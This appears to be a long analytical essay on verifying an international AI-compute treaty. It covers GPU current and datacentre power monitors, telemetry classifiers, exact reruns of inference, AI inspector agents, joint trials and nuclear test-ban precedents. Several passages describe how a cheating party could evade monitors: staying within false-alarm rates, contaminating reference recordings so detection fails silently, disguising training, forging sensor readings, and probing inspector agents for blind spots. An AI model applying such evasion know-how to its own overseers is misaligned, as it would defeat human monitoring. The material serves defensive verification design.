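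Avenhaus and Krieger also analyze inspections of real stores of used reactor fuel in Europe. Inspectors can visit at the end of each of the first three quarters, and they take a full inventory at the end of the year. Suppose they have money for only one interim visit and always notice a broken seal when they visit. They should visit at the end of the first quarter with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/6. The expected time from theft to discovery is then at most 5.5 months, whenever the theft starts. If the thief's gain grows steadily until discovery, complying is better than stealing when the penalty is more than about 1.83 times the gain per quarter. The inspectors can use the same odds without knowing the gain or the penalty, both of which are hard to estimate.

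### Hiding among the false alarms

In the 2026 discussion of Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the covert-adversary argument works only if an alarm means cheating. Instead of avoiding B's samples, A could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms and wait for B to learn from those alarms that anomalies are harmless. The reader was especially worried about the "inspector agents", AI programs that would search the sampled records for forbidden uses and would sometimes flag innocent ones. The reader argued that no investigation procedure could solve the problem, because the detector's false-positive rate limits how well anyone can tell the causes of alarms apart.

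A binding rule on which alarms to investigate would stop B from gradually learning to ignore them, but it would not help B spot a slight increase in their number. Small violations add up, and sequential tests can in principle detect them, but this can take a very long time. In the earlier example, B expected 36 false alarms a year, and A's secret training run added five real ones. If A kept cheating at that rate, B would need about 20 years of yearly totals for a 90% chance of detection with a 1% chance of a false accusation. A sequential test would usually finish sooner, but still far too late to stop a one-year training run.

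B could speed this up by checking more. With 20 times as many checks, it would expect about 730 false alarms a year, plus 100 real ones if A cheated, and one year of totals would be enough. B could also keep the original number of checks and investigate each alarm. If investigators found a definite innocent cause for 95% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, an honest year would leave about two unexplained alarms and a year of cheating about seven. If B treated six or more as suspicious, it would wrongly suspect A in about 1% of honest years and detect about two-thirds of cheating years. Using the raw totals, with a similar rate of false suspicion, it would detect fewer than one in ten.

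Both improvements depend on B knowing how many alarms to expect from honest work. Five extra alarms on top of 36 is a 14% increase, so if new software or ageing chips could change the normal rate by 15%, B couldn't be sure that A was cheating, however long it counted. A could also run badly maintained machines during the trials before the treaty, so that B would accept a high rate as normal. If B kept updating its estimate from recent records, a slow rise in violations would become part of the baseline.

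A short violation may also end before the evidence has built up, and a forgery that looks exactly like honest work adds no evidence. Even when the total crosses the alarm line, B can't tell from it whether A cheated or a batch of chips wore out. So the objection is strongest when violations are brief or well disguised, or when the detector's error rate is unstable. It is much weaker when a violation is long and B knows the normal rate well and can explain most alarms.

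### Violations in small parts, and partial penalties

A could split its training run into pieces, each too small or ambiguous to justify a penalty. Von Stengel's model allows for this kind of cheating, using nuclear theft as its example. Each theft brings a reward, and the theft that completes the material for a bomb may bring the largest. If the penalty at each step is proportional to the reward at stake, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many violations the other side plans or has already got away with. With three months, one inspection, and rewards and penalties all equal to 1, B should inspect in the first month with probability 1/4 whether A plans one violation or two. Planning two instead of one still raises A's expected gain from 1/2 to 3/4, so A can benefit from splitting even when B plays perfectly.

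That result assumes that an inspection never misses a violation. When the evidence is ambiguous, B needs to judge the pieces together. Suppose A splits its run into 100 parts, B checks them all, and each part has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 1% for honest work. One alarm is weak evidence, but if B waits for at least four alarms in 100 checks, it will catch A 74% of the time and wrongly suspect an honest A 1.8% of the time.

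If A can see the alarms, it can exploit a rule like this by stopping after the third one. By then it would have finished about 60 of the 100 parts on average, without incurring a penalty. Baker and colleagues' proposal of partial or probabilistic penalties could help. B might impose a tenth of the full penalty for each alarm, or the full penalty with a probability of one in ten. Each violating part, from the first onward, would then raise A's expected penalty by (5% − 1%) × 0.1L, or 0.4% of L, which adds up to 0.4L over the whole run.

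An honest A would also lose an average of 0.1L to false alarms over the same 100 checks. A smaller penalty would reduce this loss, but would weaken deterrence by the same proportion. If B reduced the penalty to 4% of L because an alarm had only a 4% chance of being real, a single check with 90% detection and 1% false alarms would deter only gains below about 3.6% of L. Partial penalties are therefore a poor substitute for a better test or a good investigation.

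The main advantage of partial penalties may be credibility. B might hesitate to end a treaty over an ambiguous alarm, and A would know this. If A thought B would impose the full penalty only one time in 20, a penalty a tenth as large but certain to be imposed would deter A twice as much. A lottery over whether to impose the full penalty has the same average effect as a partial penalty if A cares only about averages. But it would sometimes impose the full penalty on an innocent state, and governments seem unlikely to accept sanctions decided by a draw.

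Extra checking is probably a better first response than a fine because it burdens a cheating A more than an honest one. Both lose some time and money, but a cheating A also becomes more likely to be exposed. However, B might raise alarms just to gain access.

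## Error rates measured on AI hardware

The examples so far used invented error rates. Since late 2025, researchers have measured some real ones for two kinds of check. In the first, B reads a physical signal from A's hardware, such as electric current, to see whether the chips are doing the declared work. In the second, B reruns a declared workload and compares the results. Most of the measurements cover hours of work on one or a few chips, so they are better evidence that a check can detect cheating than of how often it would raise a false alarm at an honest data centre.

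### The current drawn by a single chip

The experiment closest to B's situation was published in November 2026. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip). The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU trained a small language model, used it for inference, ran other software or sat idle.

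Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and summarised the shape of the signal in each with 25 numbers. He then fitted a statistical model to windows of declared work only, which here meant reading prompts, generating text and idling. The model scores each new window by how much it differs from the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows from separate recordings of declared work exceeded. The monitor scores a new, overlapping window every second, and the alarm starts only when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

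Because the model needs no examples of cheating, B would not have to guess how A might disguise a training run. Kimpson tested this on a day of recordings that contained 192 bursts of training hidden inside declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four bursts short, and the monitor caught the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the burst began, and Kimpson counted these as caught after checking that the monitor seldom flagged the gaps between bursts. In 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day, the monitor raised one alarm.

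Changing the settings made little difference. The share of honest windows that exceeded the threshold ranged from 1% to 10%, and the alarm rule ranged from two windows in three to five in five. Across these settings, the monitor still caught all 188 bursts and raised at most two alarms on declared inference and four on idling.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm sounded. The monitor raised no alarm during Kimpson's 0.475 hours of declared inference, but that is too short a time to rule out a high rate. As a rule of thumb, if a test raises no false alarms in *n* hours, B can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n* an hour, which here is 6.3 an hour. A GPU running only declared inference might therefore trigger the monitor several times an hour or almost never.

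An alarm from this monitor also means only that the GPU did something A had not declared. When the GPU ran undeclared software that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a training run that trained nothing because it discarded every update to the model. These alarms are acceptable if the treaty requires A to declare all its work, but B would still have to find out what the undeclared work was.

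### Loud and silent failures

The monitor depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work that Kimpson used to fit the model and set the threshold. He changed the reference to see how the monitor would fail.

| Recordings used to fit the model | Recordings used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, generating text, idling | Generating text, idling | Caught 188 of 188 bursts | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
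| Generating text | Generating text | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 bursts | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating text | Generating text, idling | Caught none of 188 bursts | No alarms |

Kimpson calls the failure in the middle row "loud". The reference contained no idling at all, so the monitor treated an idle GPU as a violation. This made the monitor useless, but B would notice the failure at once.

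In the bottom row, Kimpson fitted the model without idling but included idling when he set the threshold. Idle windows got high scores because they looked nothing like the work used to fit the model, and this raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all of it. B would see no alarms, just as it would with a working monitor at an honest data centre.

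Inspectors could cause either failure by forgetting to record one of A's ordinary workloads. A could also try to contaminate the reference recordings with training, and Kimpson found that this too can make the monitor ineffective without raising an alarm. B would therefore need to supervise the recording closely enough to rule out any training.

B can expose a silent failure with a positive control, a job that B knows to be training. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the monitor is broken. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. But a monitor can pass an easy control and still miss disguised training. After slight contamination of the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed all of the best-hidden run. B's controls therefore have to resemble declared work about as closely as disguised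 training would.

The reference also has to cover normal day-to-day changes. In a rough check, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of a single session, and they flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged 0.6% of inference windows on the test day.

These results come from one GPU and one model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and the test day included no declared prompt reading. A commercial data centre serves many models to many customers, and B would need to include every kind of declared work in the reference. Nobody knows yet how quickly that task grows with the number of models and customers.

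### Classifiers trained on examples of training

Other researchers have given a program labelled examples of training, inference and other work, and let it learn the differences. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also measured the current drawn by one H200. They collected 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted the recordings into the three classes with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no examples of.

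In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of GPU, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall. It missed 1.1% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training windows.

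| | Kimpson | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the signal** | Probe on the supply cables | Probe on the supply cables | The chip's own sensors |
| **Hardware** | One H200 | One H200 | Nine GPU types, up to eight GPUs at once |
| **Examples of training in the fit** | None | Yes | Yes |
| **Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguises** | At least 99.9% of windows | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 43–87% |

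The bottom row may overstate how well Kimpson's approach works, because he did not test the type of disguise on which both classifiers did worst. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest figures come from an unusually hard test, in which the evader knew exactly how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Against disguises designed without that knowledge, the classifier averaged 95.2% even when it had no examples of the disguise. Once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Under a treaty, B would have no such examples until it had caught A at least once or thought of the same trick itself.

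The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%. A might accept that for a small job, but for a large one it would have to find many more chips or train for months longer, with more chances for B to notice.

A classifier that is highly accurate in one laboratory may be less accurate in another. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. One caught all the hidden training in his hardest set of runs but also flagged every window in which the GPU was reading prompts for declared inference. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed the best-hidden run completely. B therefore can't write a published false-alarm rate into a treaty. Kimpson's recordings used different workloads and equipment settings, so his results don't show which method is better. Rahman and Tajdari had more success with undisguised work,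 where a classifier fitted to eight GPU types was over 99% accurate on the ninth.

Their method has a different weakness, because A's software reads the sensors and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist in a form B could rely on. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals that would still be usable without such hardware, and reports that delays in computing and memory access can reveal patterns of use. An outside probe avoids relying on A's software, but B would have to install it next to A's chips and guard it.

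### From one chip to a data centre

If B put Kimpson's monitor on each of 10,000 GPUs, a rate of one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. This figure is only illustrative, because it rests on a single alarm from a mostly idle chip. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 5,400 false alarms an hour across the data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would produce even more if B acted on every flag. It wrongly flags 3.06% of 30-second windows, so 10,000 GPUs running only permitted jobs would generate about 37,000 false flags an hour. Waiting for several flags in a row would help if the errors were random, but a permitted job that resembles training would probably cause the same error repeatedly.

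To be 95% confident of no more than one false alarm a day across the 10,000 GPUs, testers would have to monitor 720,000 GPU-hours of honest work without an alarm. That would take 82 years on one GPU but only three days on the whole data centre, which is a strong argument for joint trials at real facilities.

B could also ignore isolated alarms. If each of the 1,100 false alarms an hour lasted ten seconds, about three GPUs would be in alarm at any moment. A secret training run on 1,000 GPUs should put most of them in alarm together, so B could wait for 50 simultaneous alarms before reacting. Independent errors would almost never produce that many, but a software update that changed how every chip ran might do so within seconds. The rule would also miss a violation on a few dozen GPUs, which may not matter if the treaty covers only large training runs.

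Another way to avoid thousands of monitors is to put one meter on the building's power supply. When many GPUs train a model together, they compute for a fraction of a second, pause to exchange results, and repeat, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training.

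Even with a 1% false-alarm rate per window, each meter would raise about three false alarms a day. The three researchers therefore combined the windows in a sequential test similar to the SPRT. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work, or about one every 670 days per meter if B restarted the test daily. The hardest disguise to detect that they found hid training in up to 73% of windows, but the test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. Most of the rest would have gone undetected however long B watched. In small-scale training, that disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

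These figures are less reliable than Kimpson's because the power data came entirely from a computer model. Its training component draws on published measurements, but nobody has checked its inference component against a real data centre. Honest work can also have a regular rhythm, for example when servers process large batches of prompts or when chips regulate their own power. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that B keep a list of harmless rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. If A saw the list, it would know which rhythms the detector ignores.

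Power readings are much worse at showing how much work the chips did. The earlier example of the 20,000-chip data centre assumed that B could estimate the total to within a standard deviation of 5%. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on A100 GPUs and finds that the energy used per calculation varies widely with conditions that A controls. In the theoretical worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in its declared mode. (The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than others.) An actual schedule hid at least 41%, equivalent to 8,200 of A's 20,000 chips. Monitoring for longer would not reduce this uncertainty, because it isn't random noise. If B could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and A were subject to several further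 restrictions, the theoretical limit would fall to 5.9%, or about 1,200 chips.

### Rerunning the declared work

In the procedure described earlier, B holds commitments to A's records, and software in a sealed environment checks and reruns a random sample of those records. B also has to be sure that the commitments cover everything that entered or left A's data centre. Technicians could fit a passive splitter to every optical fibre running into or out of the data centre. Each splitter would send a copy of the signal to a network tap, which would compute a commitment for each block of traffic.

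Neither side should be able to steer the random choice of records. A and B could each commit to a secret number, then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select a record.

If the selected record doesn't match its commitment, there are few innocent explanations, such as a damaged file or a faulty tap. There are many more if the record matches but the rerun gives a different output. Reruns also can't find a job that left no record, such as a training run whose results have not yet left the building, so B would still need physical signals to detect one.

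### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware and software.

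A model's output can also depend on batching. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change how the software arranges the sums. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests of models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size shifted the numbers by up to about one ten-millionth in a high-precision format and one ten-thousandth in a lower-precision one. With one heavily compressed format, the results depended on the other inputs in the batch and shifted by up to 0.03.

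Tiny rounding differences can visibly change a language model's output because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

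Most services make the choice partly random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If A doesn't record the seed, B's rerun will usually produce a different text even though A did nothing wrong.

Software updates can also cause differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared two versions of Nvidia's software and found differences of 1% to 5% in the values inside a model. Two runs on the same chip can also differ because some routines add numbers in whatever order the processors finish. Cankaya traced this to certain routines for compressed models and found that most current inference software avoids it.

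Finally, the hardware can fail, for example when a stray particle flips a bit or a worn chip makes an occasional mistake. A can't prevent this by keeping better records. Cankaya found that separate GPUs of the same type gave identical results, so ordinary manufacturing differences don't seem to matter. But those experiments compared different set-ups and ran for far too little time to count rare faults.

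### Accepting small differences or none

B could tolerate small differences and raise an alarm only when they add up to too much. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, B reruns the model with A's seed, so that both use the same random numbers. For each token, B scores how strongly its own run favours a different token from the one A recorded. The score is zero when the tokens match, which happens more than 98% of the time on honest hardware. B then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from set-ups it trusts.

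Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three language models, with about a million tokens for each set-up, and judged it at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. When a provider secretly used a heavily compressed version of the promised model, the method distinguished the two almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Milder compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Comparing compact summaries of the model's internal values detected heavy compression from as few as two tokens, but A would have to save those summaries as it worked.

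The results were worse when honest providers could use different hardware. For one of the three models, the normal differences between two GPU types were large enough to hide the smallest deviations. For the same model, one widely used inference program produced differences about as large as those caused by a form of compression that the researchers wanted to detect. They left that program out of their main set of honest examples. The false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on which set-ups A and B agree to call honest, and a provider using an excluded program might appear to be cheating.

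Tolerance also leaves A some room to misbehave. Cankaya argues that unexplained rounding differences give a cheating prover plausible deniability, and proposes removing them by requiring an exact match in every bit. The prover would have to record five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights of the model
- how the prover divided the work among GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

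With these fixed, reruns gave identical results unless the software used routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Nearly all of this information stays the same between requests, so recording it adds little work. A could instead use software whose results don't depend on batch size. Cankaya cites one version that slowed inference by about 20%, and another for which the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims very little slowdown.

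Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts how a GPU will round, so B would not need a copy of A's hardware. In the most complex part of a language model, the program's predictions matched all of the roughly 71 million values Cankaya compared. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used a different system and also exactly reproduced Nvidia GPUs' matrix multiplications, including those used in training.

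Finding zero errors in 71 million values does not show that the false-alarm rate is below one in 71 million. The values came from the same few calculations, and a program that handles the rounding correctly once will get millions of related values right. To measure the false-alarm rate, researchers would have to rerun many separate jobs from many machines, including old and overheated ones, over months. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

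The two methods could still produce very different numbers of false alarms. In one of Cankaya's examples, B reruns 3,200 randomly chosen texts a day, which gives it a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if A has falsified 0.1% of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each text, a tolerant check would produce about 32 false alarms a day. An exact check would produce about one a year if hardware faults spoiled one rerun in a million, or about two a week if they spoiled one in 10,000. Both fault rates are invented. B could lower the tolerant check's false-alarm rate by using more tokens for each decision, but only if it knew the normal variation well enough to set a sufficiently strict threshold.

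Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 texts of average length would take the raw computing power of about three server processors, although predicting the GPU's rounding would increase this at least tenfold.

An exact check can fail because of new kinds of innocent mistake. For example, the rerun may not match if A's staff install an update without logging it or record a batch size of 31 instead of 32. The size of the difference may help B find the cause. In Cankaya's tests, changing the number format had the largest effect, followed by the method used for one central calculation, then the type of GPU. Batch size had a smaller effect. B might therefore use exact matching to detect a problem and a tolerant comparison to judge how serious it looks.

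So far the exact method works for inference on Nvidia chips. Cankaya's rounding program does not yet cover the design that most of the largest models use, in which only part of the model handles each token. However, repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs gave matching results. Training is harder because it relies more on routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can replace these routines, and Cankaya reports that some leading developers already prefer to, but nobody has measured an error rate for exact reruns of a large training job.

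### AI inspectors

A perfect match proves only that A recorded its work correctly. The work itself might still break the treaty, for example if A used inference to produce training data for a forbidden model. Checking for this requires reading the records, and there would be far too many for people to read. In Cankaya's draft, the inspector agents mentioned earlier would read them and report only whether they found a forbidden use.

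There seems to be no published error rate for an AI inspector doing this kind of work, and measuring one would be harder than measuring a current probe's. A probe can be tested on a GPU that is known to be idle, but testing an inspector requires records that everyone agrees are innocent. Experts may disagree about whether a conversation about chip design, for example, is ordinary engineering or forbidden research, and if they do, B can't tell whether a flag is a false alarm.

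Even with clear rules, the test would have to be very large. Suppose an inspector reads a million records a day and A will accept one false alarm a day. By the rule of thumb used for Kimpson's monitor, B would need to test the inspector on three million innocent records without a false alarm. If an expert took ten minutes to confirm that each record was innocent, preparing the test would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work.

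The result would also go out of date. Kimpson notes that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended, and suggests limiting it to a fixed list by making the operator declare every workload. That can work for types of computing, since reading prompts and generating text look much the same from day to day, but not for content, because A's customers will always ask for things that were not in the test. A new product or a scientific discovery could produce thousands of harmless records unlike any the inspector had handled.

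An inspector that misreads one harmless document will probably misread similar ones, so its mistakes would also tend to come in groups. A second inspector trained on similar data would help less than B might expect. A prover that knew the inspector well could look for content that the inspector misjudges. This gives B a reason to keep some details of the inspector secret, but secrecy makes it harder for A to trust the result.

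A and B could agree on one version of the inspector and run it in an exactly repeatable way, so that A could confirm that the inspector raised a flag and B did not invent it. The inspector could still make the same mistake every time. A and B could also give the inspector a narrower task. An inspector that checks whether a record contains the code for updating a model's weights should be easier to test than one that decides whether a conversation is dangerous.

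## Joint testing and the choice of acceptable error

Suppose B switches on its monitors at A's data centre and gets three alarms in the first week. A calls them ordinary noise, but B suspects a hidden training run. If the two sides have already run the same monitors for months on work they both know to be innocent, they can look up how often three alarms occur in a week. Otherwise they have little evidence for judging the alarms, because the published error rates come from other people's chips doing other work.

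### A trial before the treaty takes effect

The trial should use real clusters in both countries. For several months the clusters would do only permitted work, and inspectors from both sides would watch closely enough to be sure of it. The trial should include software updates, failing chips and sudden peaks in demand, because a trial on well-kept machines running a single model would underestimate the false-alarm rate.

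The parties can investigate each false alarm in the trial without accusing anyone. They would record what the alarm looked like, what caused it and which evidence confirmed the cause. In an invented example, a 60-day trial produces 40 false alarms: 22 from unlogged software updates, 11 from failing chips, five from wrongly recorded batch sizes and two that remain unexplained. If A later blames an alarm on a failing chip, B will know what evidence to ask for. B will also expect about 67 alarms a year from failing chips, so 150 would look suspicious.

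The unexplained alarms matter most, because alarms from real cheating would probably be among them. Two in 60 days is a rate of about 12 a year, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 44 a year. A longer trial would narrow that interval.

To measure how many violations the monitors miss, somebody has to break the rules on purpose. A small team could run hidden training jobs at random times without telling the analysts who read the monitors, since they might look harder than usual if they expected a violation. The team could give both sides a commitment to its schedule beforehand and reveal the schedule afterwards, so that nobody could dispute which jobs it had planted. Like Kimpson's positive controls, the planted jobs have to be well disguised.

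Neither government should choose the disguises alone. If A hopes to cheat later, it has a reason to plant clumsy violations and save its best disguise. A government that wants no treaty could plant violations so small that no instrument would find them. The parties could instead appoint an independent red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. The team might forge sensor readings, tamper with the monitors, or set off so many false alarms that B stops paying attention. Wasil, Reed and colleagues called for such exercises in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

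The parties should publish the error rates with confidence intervals, but publishing every successful attack would help future violators. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests giving the more sensitive tests to a panel that both sides trust or that has security clearance. The panel would keep the methods secret and release its conclusions with uncertainty ranges. He also wants testers to agree beforehand on what the hypothetical violator can do, disclose who funds them, and have independent teams repeat the work.

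### How much a clean record proves

If each trial has a chance *p* of raising a false alarm, the chance of getting none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 1% rate and 300 trials, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% or more would therefore get through 300 trials without a false alarm less than one time in 20. After 300 clean trials, B can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but can't claim much more.

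The rule of thumb applied earlier to Kimpson's monitor comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n* when it is small.

One false alarm in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the testers would need about 470 trials with no more than one false alarm. They should fix the number of trials in advance, because if they can extend the test after every bad result, they will approve faulty monitors more often than the 95% figure implies.

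The same calculation works for missed violations. To be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 90% of violations, the red team must plant 29 and the monitor must catch them all. If the monitor misses one, the team must plant 46 in total. The result covers only the kinds of disguise the team tried, however many times it tried them.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 clean trials consist of 30 on each of ten clusters, and the typical fault is a bad installation that affects every trial on a cluster. B then has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is about 26%. B would learn more from a few trials on each of many clusters.

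### What the parties should put in writing

A and B should write down what they have agreed before the first real alarm, because afterwards each will know which interpretation suits it. An annex to their treaty might contain entries like these, with invented numbers:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Violation to be caught** | Undeclared training on 1,000 or more chips, added up across all sites |
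| **Time allowed** | 14 days from the start of training |
| **Missed violations** | At most 10%, shown with 95% confidence on planted violations |
| **False alarms** | At most one a month at each data centre, shown with 95% confidence on permitted work |
| **Known faults** | Each fault's expected frequency and the evidence that confirms it |
| **Recalibration** | A short retest after each software update and a full trial for each new type of chip |

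The two error rates mean little without the first two entries. A monitor that catches 90% of training runs on 10,000 chips may catch hardly any runs on 500 chips. If the monitor takes six months to detect a run, A may have finished and copied its model by then. Daley points out that B would then learn about the violation too late for the information to serve as a warning.

Confirming the false-alarm entry in this example would take a trial with no false alarms, lasting three months at one data centre or one month at three similar ones.

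The list of known faults could help A cheat if B accepted any alarm that resembled a listed fault. Each entry should therefore specify evidence that A would find hard to fake, such as the failed chip itself.

Data centres change too often for a full trial after every update. For minor changes, the parties could replay a fixed set of innocent recordings and planted violations and check that the monitor gives the same answers. The old threshold should stay in force until both sides approve a new one; otherwise A could avoid checks by updating constantly. B should compare each new baseline with the original trial as well as the previous baseline, so that many small changes don't gradually hide a violation.

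Nuclear test-ban negotiators nearly adopted a threshold that would have treated the United States and the Soviet Union very differently. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts believed corresponded to about 20 kilotons. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that scientists later found this magnitude meant about 10 kilotons at the American test site in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. Local geology affects how strongly an explosion shakes distant instruments. A single alarm score for AI chips could be just as uneven if testers calibrated it in only one country.

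Calibration can also continue for years after the parties agree on a treaty. Governments completed the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. According to the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR, specialists from about 20 countries began a further effort in 1999 to make the treaty's monitoring network better at locating events, with annual seminars over five years.

### Three inspections or seven

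A trial can show that a monitor detects 75% of violations at one threshold and 84% at another that produces more false alarms. A and B could choose between them using the rule that sets a threshold by the harm of each type of error, but they would first have to agree on those harms. Between 1958 and 1963, American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice when they tried to ban all nuclear tests.

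Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. An unexplained tremor was therefore like an alarm, and the United States wanted to send inspectors to the site. The Soviet Union feared that they would spy. According to Daley, by early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Richards and Zavales instead report that Khrushchev offered two or three inspections and President Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and that three and seven were the numbers of automatic seismic stations under discussion.

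The difference between three and seven inspections did affect the chance of detection. American data from 1962 suggested that 10 to 15 tremors a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Suppose there were 12 such earthquakes and one secret test, and that inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test site when they visited one. Three inspections would have a 23% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 54% chance. With two secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 40% and 77%.

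Those percentages don't show whether a government would be deterred, or how much spying it should accept in return. In 1959 the Soviet Union argued that the number of inspections was a political matter, while Western negotiators wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. But in 1960 the United States proposed a quota of about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and by the end of 1962 it had cut that number by more than half. Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

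The technical estimates were also poor. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. His testimony relied on eight underground explosions, only two of which had produced enough seismic data to evaluate the proposed network. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number of such earthquakes was about zero. At that rate, even three inspections a year would have been ample for explosions of that size, although smaller ones would have been harder to identify.

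The 1963 treaty between the two powers and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Over the next three decades, nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a full ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But they doubt that Congress would have supported one in 1963, even with an agreed number of inspections.

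### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley summarises it, treats whether verification is adequate as a political judgment. Tests can establish the smallest violation the instruments detect, how often they raise false alarms and what evasion would cost. Those results rule out some claims about a treaty, but governments still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

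Demanding critics can improve a verification system. In 1958 the physicist Edward Teller complained that an American panel studying a test ban had ignored deliberate evasion. A year later Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but did not accept that it would work in practice. Worries in this period led the US government to spend far more on seismology, which produced much better instruments.

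Proposed rules need testing too. In 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton nuclear explosion about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres, so it would have been classified as an earthquake. A Soviet proposal would have let inspectors search only 200 square kilometres around the estimated location, and the real site was outside that area. Planting a violation in a trial of an AI agreement could expose a bad inspection rule in the same way.

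But critics can also use a real weakness to block a treaty. A US government panel thought that a cavity would probably weaken the signal only about tenfold, yet in March 1963 Romney told Congress that the factor could be 200. A US project to test the idea had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting to build its cavity. Opponents of a ban could assume that evasion was easy, while supporters could stress how hard it was. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, where some objections will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements" and others will identify real defects.

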